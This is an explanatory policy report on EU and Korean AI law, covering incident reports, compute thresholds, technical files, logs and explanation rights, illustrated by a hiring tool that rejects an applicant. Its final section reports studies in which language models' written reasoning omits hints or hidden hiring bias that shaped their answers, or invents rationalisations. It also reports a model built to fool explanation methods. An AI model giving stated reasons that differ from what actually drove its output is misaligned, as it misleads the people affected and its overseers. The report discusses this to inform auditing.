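BSA's list would exclude too much. BSA quotes the EU definition of a serious incident as a model, but that definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which BSA's list omits. A covered system that discriminated against a hundred thousand applicants would not trigger a report unless somebody was also hurt or lost a lot of money. The Ministry could instead require reports of rights violations above a minimum scale or severity.

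The draft also does not make clear whether the 24-hour deadline runs from the first suspicion, from a reasonable belief or from confirmation. BSA wants it to run from confirmation, and wants the Korean deadlines to move closer to those in Europe and California. However, the European deadlines for frontier models begin at reasonable suspicion, so BSA is asking for Europe's longer deadlines with a later start. The company investigating an incident would also decide when it is confirmed, and may be slow to do so.

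BSA has the better argument about the final report. Within 15 days of the first report, a company would have to establish the cause, measure the damage, remove the remaining risk and plan how to prevent a recurrence. It might manage this for a software fault, but researchers may need months to find out why a model deceived its users. BSA's preferred deadline, "as soon as practicable", is very loose. The Code's combination of monthly updates and a final report after the incident is over would probably work better. BSA also asks the Ministry to let companies use their existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents, which seems easy to grant.

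It is unclear whether the Ministry has finished the notice. In mid-November, ZDNet Korea explained Article 32 using only the Act and the decree, which is weak evidence that the notice was still a draft. The Ministry had some reason to wait, because the study group's reform was planned for the same quarter.

### Whether compute picks out the right models

Training compute largely determines who has these duties, but Park objects that it leaves out the computing a model does while answering. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which may give the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the training compute. The small model could be dangerous and still fall below both thresholds.

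The case for compute is mostly practical. M can estimate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The figure is also hard to fake through deliberate underperformance. These qualities suit a first filter, as long as there is another way to catch the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can do this by designating models. Once a model is covered, the Code also partly addresses Park's point, because M may schedule interim tests according to the compute the model uses to answer as well as the compute used to train it.

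Korea's two extra conditions can exempt a harmless, very large model from the duties, but they cannot bring in a dangerous model that took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kim Seong-won's bill would close that gap by letting the state designate dangerous models. 안 reports the sponsors' view that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models or cyber threats. This omits Article 32, although that article contains nothing specific about cyberattacks.

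Another bill, from Kim Hyun and eleven others, focuses on how AI is used. However much computing went into the model, companies would have to decide in advance what an AI agent may do and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. As of 7 August, according to 안, neither bill had passed the Assembly's science committee.

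## Writing and keeping the records

An inspector who visits firm A two years after a sale has to rely on what people wrote down at the time about the tests and the recruiters' decisions. Both laws therefore require records. In the EU, companies must give the authorities a detailed file on request. Korea requires less detail but makes companies publish a summary.

In the table, M is again the company that trained the general-purpose model inside A's tool.

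| Record | Who produces it | Main reader | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | A | Authorities | 10 years |
| EU quality management documents | A | Authorities | 10 years |
| EU declaration of conformity | A | Authorities | 10 years |
| EU automatic logs | The tool; A or C stores them | A, C and authorities | At least 6 months |
| EU model documentation | M | The AI Office, and firms like A | 10 years under the Code of Practice |
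| Korean records of high-impact measures | A and B | The Ministry | 5 years in the September 2025 drafts |
| Korean website summary | A and B | The public | – |

### The technical file

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, A must write the technical documentation before it sells the tool and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, clearly enough for an authority to check. It must include at least the nine items listed in Annex IV.

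| Item | What A writes about the screening tool |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version and its relation to earlier versions, hardware and software, the recruiter's screen, instructions for use |
| 2. Development | Design choices and assumptions, outside models, origin and cleaning of the data, computing used, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity |
| 3. Operation and limits | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable side effects, sources of discrimination, human oversight, input data |
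| 4. Metrics | Why the chosen measures of performance suit this tool |
| 5. Risk management | The process under Article 9 |
| 6. Changes | What A has altered during the tool's life |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or how A met the requirements without them |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of A's formal statement that the tool complies |
| 9. Monitoring | How A will check performance after the sale, including the monitoring plan |

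The second item is the longest and probably the most revealing. A has to state what the tool is designed to optimise for. Suppose A trained it to predict whom past recruiters hired, because A had no data on who later did the job well. An inspector who reads this can see, before looking at any test, how the tool might repeat the recruiters' prejudices.

The same item requires test reports to be "dated and signed by the responsible persons", which makes it harder to invent a test later. A can sign and date its test limits in the same way.

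Planned changes also belong here. If A describes how it will retrain the tool every quarter and check the result, retraining according to that plan is not a substantial modification. Unplanned retraining may be one, and would then require a new conformity assessment. A therefore has a reason to describe its plans broadly, but an inspector could fairly object that "regular improvements" does not identify any particular change.

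A cannot write everything itself, because it may not know how M trained the underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, restates the rule that A and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access A needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Article 18 requires A to keep the file for ten years after placing the system on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, according to the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Software usually changes within ten years, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether a new version restarts the ten-year period. The cautious course is to keep each version's file for ten years from that version's release.

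AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives a worked example in its non-binding guide to the technical file. A start-up that sells software for deciding promotions keeps its documentation in a wiki with version control and names a person responsible for each part. It keeps backups in the cloud and deposits the access details with a notary for ten years, because start-ups often close within that time and their passwords can be lost. The Act leaves each member state to decide how the documents stay available after a bankruptcy.

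### Quality management and the simplified forms

The technical file describes one product. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, the written policies and procedures a company applies to all its high-risk products. The system has thirteen elements, including design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting, record-keeping, and a statement of who is accountable for what. For example, the technical file might show that version 3.2.1 passed a test on 24 January, while the quality management system should show who may release a version and that nobody may do so without a signed test report.

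The Omnibus made this lighter for smaller companies, but not equally for all of them:

- Small and medium-sized companies, and now small mid-caps, may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. Orrick gives the financial limits for a small mid-cap as €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.
- All of these companies may also scale their quality management to their size.
- Only small and medium-sized companies may meet some elements of quality management in a simplified way, and only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Before the amendment, this option was for microenterprises.

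The form simplifies how a company presents the nine items but keeps all of them. A company that wants to simplify has to use the Commission's form, but the amendment sets no deadline for that form. The Commission's template for the monitoring plan is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

One can reasonably object to tying relief to company size, since a vendor with ten employees can screen a million applicants. The legislators answer that small firms must still reach the same level of protection. Whether firms can show this with a shorter form will depend on how the Commission designs it.

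### What the logs must record

A log is an automatic record of events while a system is running. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it is sold, and monitor its operation when customers use it.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring tools, so A must work out what to log from the three purposes.

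A European standard should eventually narrow the choice. CEN released a draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish the standard in May 2027. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose.

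That definition concerns the system as a whole rather than individual decisions. A's logs might prove that version 3.2.1 ran normally all day on 14 March without showing why it rejected D. A company that wants to answer applicants' complaints should log more than the definition seems to require.

A and C each keep the logs under their own control. If the tool runs on A's servers, A will have most of them. Both must keep their logs for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise.

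Six months is short for a hiring tool. In the earlier example, the redesigned tool began rejecting more of the qualified people in one group after about a year. If A had deleted everything older than six months, it could not have compared the new pattern with the old one. The ten-year technical file would not have helped, because it contains tests rather than decisions.

The draft standard requires logs to be kept longer where harm is irreversible, until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. It seems better to treat D's rejection as irreversible because that particular job has gone to another person, though a vendor could argue that it is reversible because D can apply elsewhere.

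The logs need little storage, about two gigabytes for a million applications at two kilobytes each. Privacy is a better reason to delete them, since they contain personal data about applicants and recruiters. A can reduce the problem by logging an application number and leaving the name and CV with C.

### Following one rejection

The entries below are examples of records A and C might keep about D. A "fingerprint" is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

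| Record | Held by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring log | A | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07. Application 0192, job 5521. Tool 3.2.1, model fingerprint 9c41e7, settings 18. Score 41, rank 180 of 200. Recommendation: reject. |
| Review log | A | 15 March 2028, 09:16:30. Application 0192. Reviewer 07 opened it for 25 seconds and confirmed the rejection. No reason entered. |
| Settings record | C | Settings 18, from 13 March 2028. Administrator 02 raised the cut-off score from 40 to 45. |
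| Release record | A | Tool 3.2.1, released 1 February 2028. Model fingerprint 9c41e7, training run 311, data set 12, test report T-88. |
| Test report | A | T-88, signed 24 January 2028. Tool 3.2.1, cut-off 40. Wrongful rejections after review: 30 of 1,000 and 40 of 1,000. Within the limits signed on 10 January. |

An inspector uses D's application number to find the tool version and fingerprint. The fingerprint matches the one in the release record, so A has not quietly replaced the model. The release record refers to test report T-88, which shows that the tool passed.

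But T-88 used a cut-off of 40, and C had raised the cut-off to 45 the day before the tool scored D. D scored 41 and would have passed at the tested setting. A's favourable test result therefore provides little evidence about this rejection, and the next question is whether A tested other cut-offs or warned customers against changing them. The inspector may also want to ask the reviewer about those 25 seconds.

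The chain depends on identifiers that appear in more than one record. The AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide links ordinary engineering tools to Article 12 through these identifiers. A log of each output identifies inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, version numbers identify the data sets, and a run number lets engineers reconstruct how they produced a model. Most good software teams already have some of these tools, so A's extra work is mainly to connect them and stop people deleting old entries.

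If C still has the CV, A can also run it through version 3.2.1 again with the same settings. An identical output is strong evidence that the log is accurate. But some language models give slightly different answers each time, so A also has to save the original output and any settings that control randomness.

### How the trail breaks

The most common temptation is to write the file after the tool is built. Suppose A built its tool in 2025 and writes up the design in November 2027. Two of the engineers have left, and nobody remembers why the team dropped one set of training data, but it would be easy to make up a plausible reason. Many vendors will be in this position because their products predate the duties. A late record is still useful if the company dates it truthfully and admits what it no longer knows. Backdating the record is worse than leaving a gap because it misleads the inspector.

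Missing version numbers are harder to notice. A may number its own releases while M updates the underlying model without changing its name. A's log would then show "tool 3.2.1" before and after the update, although the scores had shifted. A needs the exact version of M's model in every log entry, and a contract that requires M to announce changes. The customer's settings need version numbers too, as D's case shows.

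Other logs are complete, but nobody can reconstruct a decision from them. Many programs record that a request arrived, took 300 milliseconds and produced no error, which is useful for maintenance but leaves out the score and the cut-off. Recruiters may also make the final decision outside the tool. If they export the ranking to a spreadsheet and send rejections by email, the last entry in A's log is a recommendation. Article 12 covers events that the AI system records automatically, so it gives nobody a clear duty to log what the recruiter did next. In its companion guide on records, AESIA lists the identity of the user or system behind an event among the usual contents of an entry, but this helps only if the event happens inside the system.

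### Records about the model underneath

Article 53 requires M to keep the technical documentation described in Annex XI, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. M must give firms that build on its model, such as A, the shorter set of information in Annex XII. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

*Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, a copy of the annex from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that the documentation's level of detail should suit the model's size and risk profile. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training method, data sources, and computing and energy use. Models with systemic risk need more, including evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing. This documentation is separate from the safety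 reports on frontier models.

Annex XII covers the information A needs to connect to the model and understand its abilities and limits, such as the accepted formats, the maximum input size and the kinds of training data. It does not list M's evaluation results, so A has to test for itself whether the model treats two groups of applicants alike.

Open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for a volunteer project, and outsiders can examine the model directly. But they can't see the training data in the weights, so A may have large gaps in its own file.

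The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice combines the two annexes into a single Model Documentation Form, which marks who may see each item. Companies that sign the chapter keep each version for ten years after releasing the model and normally answer requests from firms like A within 14 days. A fixed form makes blanks easy to spot, which is probably its main advantage over a long report in the company's own words.

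### Korea's files and public summaries

Article 34(1)5 of the Korean Act requires operators of high-impact AI to prepare and keep documents that show what they did to make it safe and reliable. The article has no equivalent of Annex IV's nine items or of automatic logs. A Korean file could therefore show in detail that A had a good plan but contain nothing about application 0192.

Baker Botts reports that the September 2025 drafts set a default retention period of five years, half the EU period for technical files. The Ministry revised part of the draft decree in November, so companies should check the period in the final text.

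The drafts required operators to publish on their websites the main contents of the risk management plan, the explanation plan and the user protection measures, with the name and contact details of the person responsible. The decree in force keeps the duty to publish, except for trade secrets.

D could not normally read A's EU technical file, but could read A's Korean summary and write to a named person. Journalists and competitors could read the summary too, and might notice if a vendor's plan was much thinner than its rivals'. But D would first have to find out that C used A's tool. The summary describes plans, not results, and A could withhold most of what an applicant would want to know as a trade secret. The EU file is much more likely to contain the evidence, but it is useful only if an authority asks for it and has somebody qualified to read it. Requiring A to publish its error rates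 for each group would combine the two approaches, but neither law clearly requires this.

B's share of the Korean paperwork is uncertain. In December 2025 BSA asked the Ministry to delete a draft clause that let a reseller rely on the developer's work. The clause treated the reseller as having taken the measures in Article 34(1), which include human oversight and documentation. BSA objected that only the company that knows the conditions of use can do those two things. The objection is a fair reading of the draft, but deleting the whole clause would have made B repeat A's work. Limiting the clause to risk management, explanation and user protection would have been enough.

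### How complete real documentation is

No one can yet measure the quality of the EU's files on high-risk AI systems, because the duty to write them has not taken effect. The evidence on voluntary documentation is not encouraging.

*What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues, analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Model cards are short descriptions that developers attach to their models. About 74% had a completed section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Environmental impact came last, at 2%. Many of these models are hobby projects, so the figures probably understate what a commercial vendor would write. Even so, developers describe what they built much more often than how well it works or where it fails, and Annex IV requires all three.

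Large companies also leave gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scored developers of major models out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the 2025 index had new questions and new companies. The index also measures only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may have excellent private records. Still, IBM's score suggests that a commercial developer can produce thorough documentation.

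The closest evidence on hiring comes from New York City, where employers must publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Korea similarly imposes a duty to publish but lets companies classify their own systems, so it could be equally hard to tell whether a company that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

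### Whether paperwork replaces safety

Critics of documentation duties worry that engineers will spend their time on forms instead of tests, and that a thick file will reassure people who should be asking questions. This has happened in military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, a formal written argument that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that the document was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

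But in the same review, Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The mistake was writing the document to confirm what everyone already believed. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, and having the people who knew the aircraft write more of the content.

A could make the same mistake by paying a consultant to fill in Annex IV after the engineers have finished. The records of D's rejection, by contrast, are useful because they showed that the test did not cover the setting C was using. If A reads its logs, it can find this gap before an inspector does, and either test the higher cut-off or block it. To check whether A's paperwork affects its work, an inspector could ask for one release that A delayed because of a test report.

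## Explaining results to users and to the people affected

An inspector could use A's and C's records to work out what happened to D's application. But D has only a rejection letter, and employer C may know little more than the score on its screen. Several laws require a fuller explanation. In the table, GDPR stands for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What they explain |
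|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | A | C | How to interpret the tool's output and use it properly |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | C | D | The AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever controls the processing, usually C | D | The logic of an automated decision and its consequences |
| Korean AI Basic Act, Article 34 | A and B | C, on the Ministry's reading | The result, the main criteria and an overview of the training data |
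| Korean Personal Information Protection Act | C | D | The result, the main data used and their influence |
| Korean Credit Information Act | Lenders and credit bureaus | The person assessed | The result, the main criteria and an overview of the data used |

The three European duties are easy to confuse. A could write an excellent manual for C that D never sees. C could tell D that a recruiter used a score in rejecting her, which would partly satisfy Article 86, without explaining how the software produced the score.

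### The manual for the employer

Article 13 requires A to design the tool so that C can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A must also supply instructions for use that cover the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, conditions that could make it less accurate, known risks, oversight measures and how to read the logs. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover how well the tool works for particular groups. The Omnibus did not change the article, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*.

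The instructions can change a recruiter's decision. Suppose the pass mark is 75, D scores 69, and rewording a CV without changing any facts can move the score by 8 points. D is then too close to the pass mark for the recruiter to reject her on the score alone. The recruiter will know this only if A has measured the effect and described it in the instructions. A later section covers whether explanations help recruiters catch errors.

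Two of the required items deal directly with explanation. "Where applicable", A must describe the tool's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and must give C information for interpreting that output. "Where applicable" seems to allow for tools that can't provide such explanatory information. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explanation techniques to both items.

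C's duty to D under Article 86 has no such exception. Article 13 requires enough transparency for A and C to meet their obligations, but it covers only the obligations in one section of the Act, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. So C could owe D an explanation that its software cannot produce, even if A has not clearly broken the law. C can protect itself by asking for a sample explanation before it buys the tool and requiring such explanations in the contract.

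### What the Court of Justice requires

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

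An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same method had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which had to let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

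The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must do more than sound reasonable. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, the company had to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. A company that makes this claim must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. So A may be able to keep its exact formula from D, but it must still give D some explanation, and it may have to show the formula to the authority or a court.

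### When a recruiter makes the decision

This GDPR right applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If any human approval removed the right, C could avoid explaining anything by having a recruiter click "confirm".

The Court made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on a German credit bureau. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* says the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. If C's recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score, the same reasoning probably applies to A's tool. The duty would fall on A, C or both, depending on who controls the processing.

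Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to go further. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, D can ask C for "clear and meaningful explanations" if C based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal effects or affects D in a similarly significant way. D must also consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, or medical devices and other products that are high-risk only under Annex I.

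How much the AI must have influenced the decision is less clear. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the AI's output, while the recital refers to decisions based mainly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, read the article broadly, as covering in principle any use that by its nature can substantially influence the outcome. They reason that *SCHUFA* already extended the GDPR right a long way, so a narrow Article 86 would add almost nothing. Wendehorst had drafted proposals that contributed to the article, so she isn't a neutral reader, but courts do tend to avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless.

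Wendehorst and Dorffner also write that once A has put a high-risk tool on the market, C cannot escape the duty to explain by arguing that it used the tool only for preparatory work. They add that even if D only suspects that AI was involved, C may have to give some account of how it decided, provided there are objective signs of AI use, such as frequent use of AI in the sector.

Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR already entitles D to the explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may therefore have limited practical effect. The right probably matters most where recruiters do more than confirm the score but still give it real weight. C would often find it easier to write one letter that satisfies both laws than to work out which one applies to each applicant.

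BEUC, Europe's main consumer lobby, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should also help people identify breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, so that they can complain to an authority. The purpose is reasonable, but Article 86 mentions only the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, and C may know little about A's training data. BEUC also proposes that a company which refuses to explain should give its reasons within a short, fixed time. This would be a small burden for C, and D could at least see what she had to dispute.

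### Whether Article 86 already applies

The Omnibus left unclear when this right takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The amending text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the text is read literally, D could already ask C for an explanation.

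But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk are among those postponed to 2 December 2027. C probably cannot owe a duty that depends on a classification not yet in effect, so the later date seems the better reading, though the text is not conclusive.

The exemption for older, unchanged systems could delay the right much longer, because it also covers deployers like C. If C uses an unchanged tool from before December 2027, D might have no right under Article 86 even in 2029, while someone applying to a competitor that uses a newer tool would have one. The GDPR right applies now, regardless of the tool's age.

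### Explanations under Korean law

Article 34(1)2 of the Korean AI Basic Act requires operators of high-impact AI to make and carry out an explanation plan. In Park's translation, the plan covers the AI's final results "to the extent technically feasible", the main criteria behind them, and an overview of the data used to develop and run the AI. Cooley describes this as a duty to provide a "meaningful explanation", but the translated article does not use that phrase or set a standard for the quality of the explanation.

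The feasibility condition could weaken the duty considerably, because a vendor might choose a model that nobody can interpret and then argue that explaining its results is not feasible. The CJEU rejected a similar excuse under the GDPR. A fairer test would be what a competent developer could explain about such a tool, including by approximate methods. The grammar also leaves some doubt about whether the condition applies to all three items or only to the results.

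The overview of training data has no direct counterpart in Article 86 and could be quite informative. If A disclosed that the tool had learned from one company's hiring between 2015 and 2022, when 80% of the people hired were men, C would know what to check first. But because the Ministry counts C as the user, nothing in this article clearly requires anyone to pass the overview on to D.

Park adds that which explanation is useful depends on the kind of risk. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool needs to know the criteria. For a system that controls trains, safety standards, test procedures and incident logs are more informative. Article 34 lists the same items for both types of system.

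On the Ministry's reading of the AI Basic Act, C has no high-impact duties, but it may still owe D an explanation under Korea's privacy law. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation or review of a fully automated decision. They can also refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, with exceptions for consent, contracts and statutory authority. The decree under that Act requires a concise and meaningful explanation of the result, the main kinds of personal data used and how they influenced the result. C normally has 30 days to respond.

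A recruiter's involvement can again affect whether a candidate has a right to an explanation. Guidance from the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, excludes cases in which a personnel committee actually makes the decision and uses the AI's output only as reference material. Korea has no equivalent of Article 86 of the EU AI Act to cover those cases.

Borrowers have stronger rights than job applicants. Under Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, people can ask a lender or credit bureau whether it evaluates them automatically. If it does, they can obtain the result, the main criteria and an overview of the underlying information, a list that closely resembles the one in Article 34(1)2 of the AI Basic Act. They can also submit information in their favour and ask for a new calculation. The credit law covers automated evaluation, so it probably matters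 less whether a loan officer signs the final decision. A bank that builds its own loan tool may have no duties under the AI Basic Act, but it would still have to explain its automated scores.

### Working out one explanation

Suppose A had built a very simple version of its tool, with the formula:

score = 50 + 3 × years of experience + 0.4 × test result − 6 × years out of work

The pass mark is 75. The average applicant has five years of experience, a test result of 60 and half a year out of work. D has three years of experience, a test result of 55 and two years out of work.

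Average applicant: 50 + 15 + 24 − 3 = 86

D: 50 + 9 + 22 − 12 = 69

| | Average applicant | D | Points D loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 5 | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Test result | 60 | 55 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Years out of work | 0.5 | 2 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 |
| Score | 86 | 69 | 17 |

More than half of the 17-point shortfall comes from time out of work. D is only 6 points below the pass mark, so one year less out of work would have brought her to exactly 75. Two more years of experience or 15 more points on the test would have had the same effect. If a recruiter had confirmed the rejection, C could write to her:

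> Our screening software scored your application 69, and the pass mark was 75. It used your three years of experience, your test result of 55 and your two years out of work. Compared with the average applicant, you lost the most points for time out of work. One year less out of work, two more years of experience or 15 more points on the test would have brought you to 75. A recruiter then reviewed your application and relied mainly on the score.

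The letter gives D the logic behind the decision, as the GDPR requires, and its last sentence describes the AI's role. D can also check the facts. If her test result was really 75 and the software misread it as 55, the correct score is 77 and she should have passed.

The breakdown should also worry A. Suppose D spent the two years on parental leave. The formula doesn't include sex or children, but if women take more of this leave than men, time out of work is partly a proxy for both. The formula also penalizes each year of leave twice, so compared with a year of work, D loses 3 points for the missing experience and 6 for the gap, a total of 9.

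One letter cannot establish discrimination, because D might be an unusual case. A would have to compare the scores of many men and women and check whether people with gaps do the job less well. If not, A could drop the term. That would add 3 points to the average score, so A might also raise the pass mark by 3, to 78, to keep the test about as hard. D would then score 81 and pass.

Even with a formula this simple, the breakdown depends on whom D is compared with. An applicant with four years of experience, a test result of 55 and one and a half years out of work scores exactly 75. Compared with this applicant, D loses 3 points for experience and 3 for time out of work, so time out of work no longer looks like the main reason. C should therefore state whom it is comparing D with, and use the same comparison for everyone.

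Detailed letters can also reveal A's formula. It has four unknown numbers, the constant and three weights, so four applicants whose backgrounds differ enough could work them out by comparing their scores. With a formula this small, A has reason to worry about trade secrets. A larger model would be much harder to reconstruct, and A could give some of the reasons without the exact scores.

### Explaining a neural network

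A neural network may have millions of parameters, and A cannot point to a single one as the penalty for time out of work. Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to the score. One of the best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It starts from typical applicants, substitutes D's details one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each detail causes. For the formula above, this gives the same 6, 2 and 9 points.

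The results are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose a network deducts 12 points only from people who have both little experience and a long gap. If the method adds D's experience first, the score doesn't change until it adds the gap, so it attributes all 12 points to the gap. In the opposite order, it attributes them all to experience. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns 6 points to each input. But closing the gap alone would restore all 12 points, so D would underestimate her gain if she took it to be the 6 points assigned to the gap.

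LIME, published by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, works differently. It slightly alters an application many times, records the scores and fits a simple formula to them. The formula may be accurate for applications similar to D's but poor for others. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several popular methods and found that they often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most. The practitioners they studied often resolved these conflicts with rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method.

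A dishonest vendor could go further and build a model that deceives the explanation methods. Dylan Slack and colleagues did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Their model judged real defendants by race but ignored race in the artificial cases that the methods generate, so the methods often attributed its decisions to an irrelevant feature. An inspector should therefore ask A for access to the tool as well as its explanations.

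A counterfactual, such as "with one year less out of work you would have passed", is easier to verify because A can change one fact, run the tool again and see whether the result changes, however complicated the model is. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form of explanation for the GDPR in 2017, and the CJEU's suggestion about varying the data supports a similar approach.

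The weakness is that C chooses which counterfactual to send. It could truthfully tell D that 15 more points on the test would have been enough, without mentioning the gap. D would study harder for the next test, and nobody would ask about parental leave. To prevent this, A could build the tool to report the smallest sufficient change for every input that affected the score, including inputs D cannot change.

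A could also avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), because simpler models are often about as accurate on structured data. A should at least try one on data such as years of experience and test results before choosing a network. Free-text CVs and recorded interviews are harder to reduce to a short formula.

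### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

If A's tool uses a language model to read a CV, the model can write a paragraph explaining a low score. The paragraph is usually clear and specific, and C could paste it into a letter. But the model generates this explanation much as it generates any other text, and the explanation may leave out what changed the score.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for instance a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned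 it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and invented facts or arguments to support each answer. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly in the first experiment and very well in this one, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about other kinds of concealment.

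In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked several models to screen CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. When they added realistic details about the company and told the models to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, with Black candidates favoured over white ones and women over men. In a related post, they reported that the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so a rejected man who asked for the model's reasons would have received an ordinary account of his qualifications.

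Asking a model for a counterfactual instead does not reliably solve the problem. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked models to change an input so that their own prediction would change. The models usually succeeded, but made much larger changes than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible change, they typically changed too little to alter the prediction. Counterfactuals should therefore be found by running the tool again with altered facts, not by relying on the model's guess.

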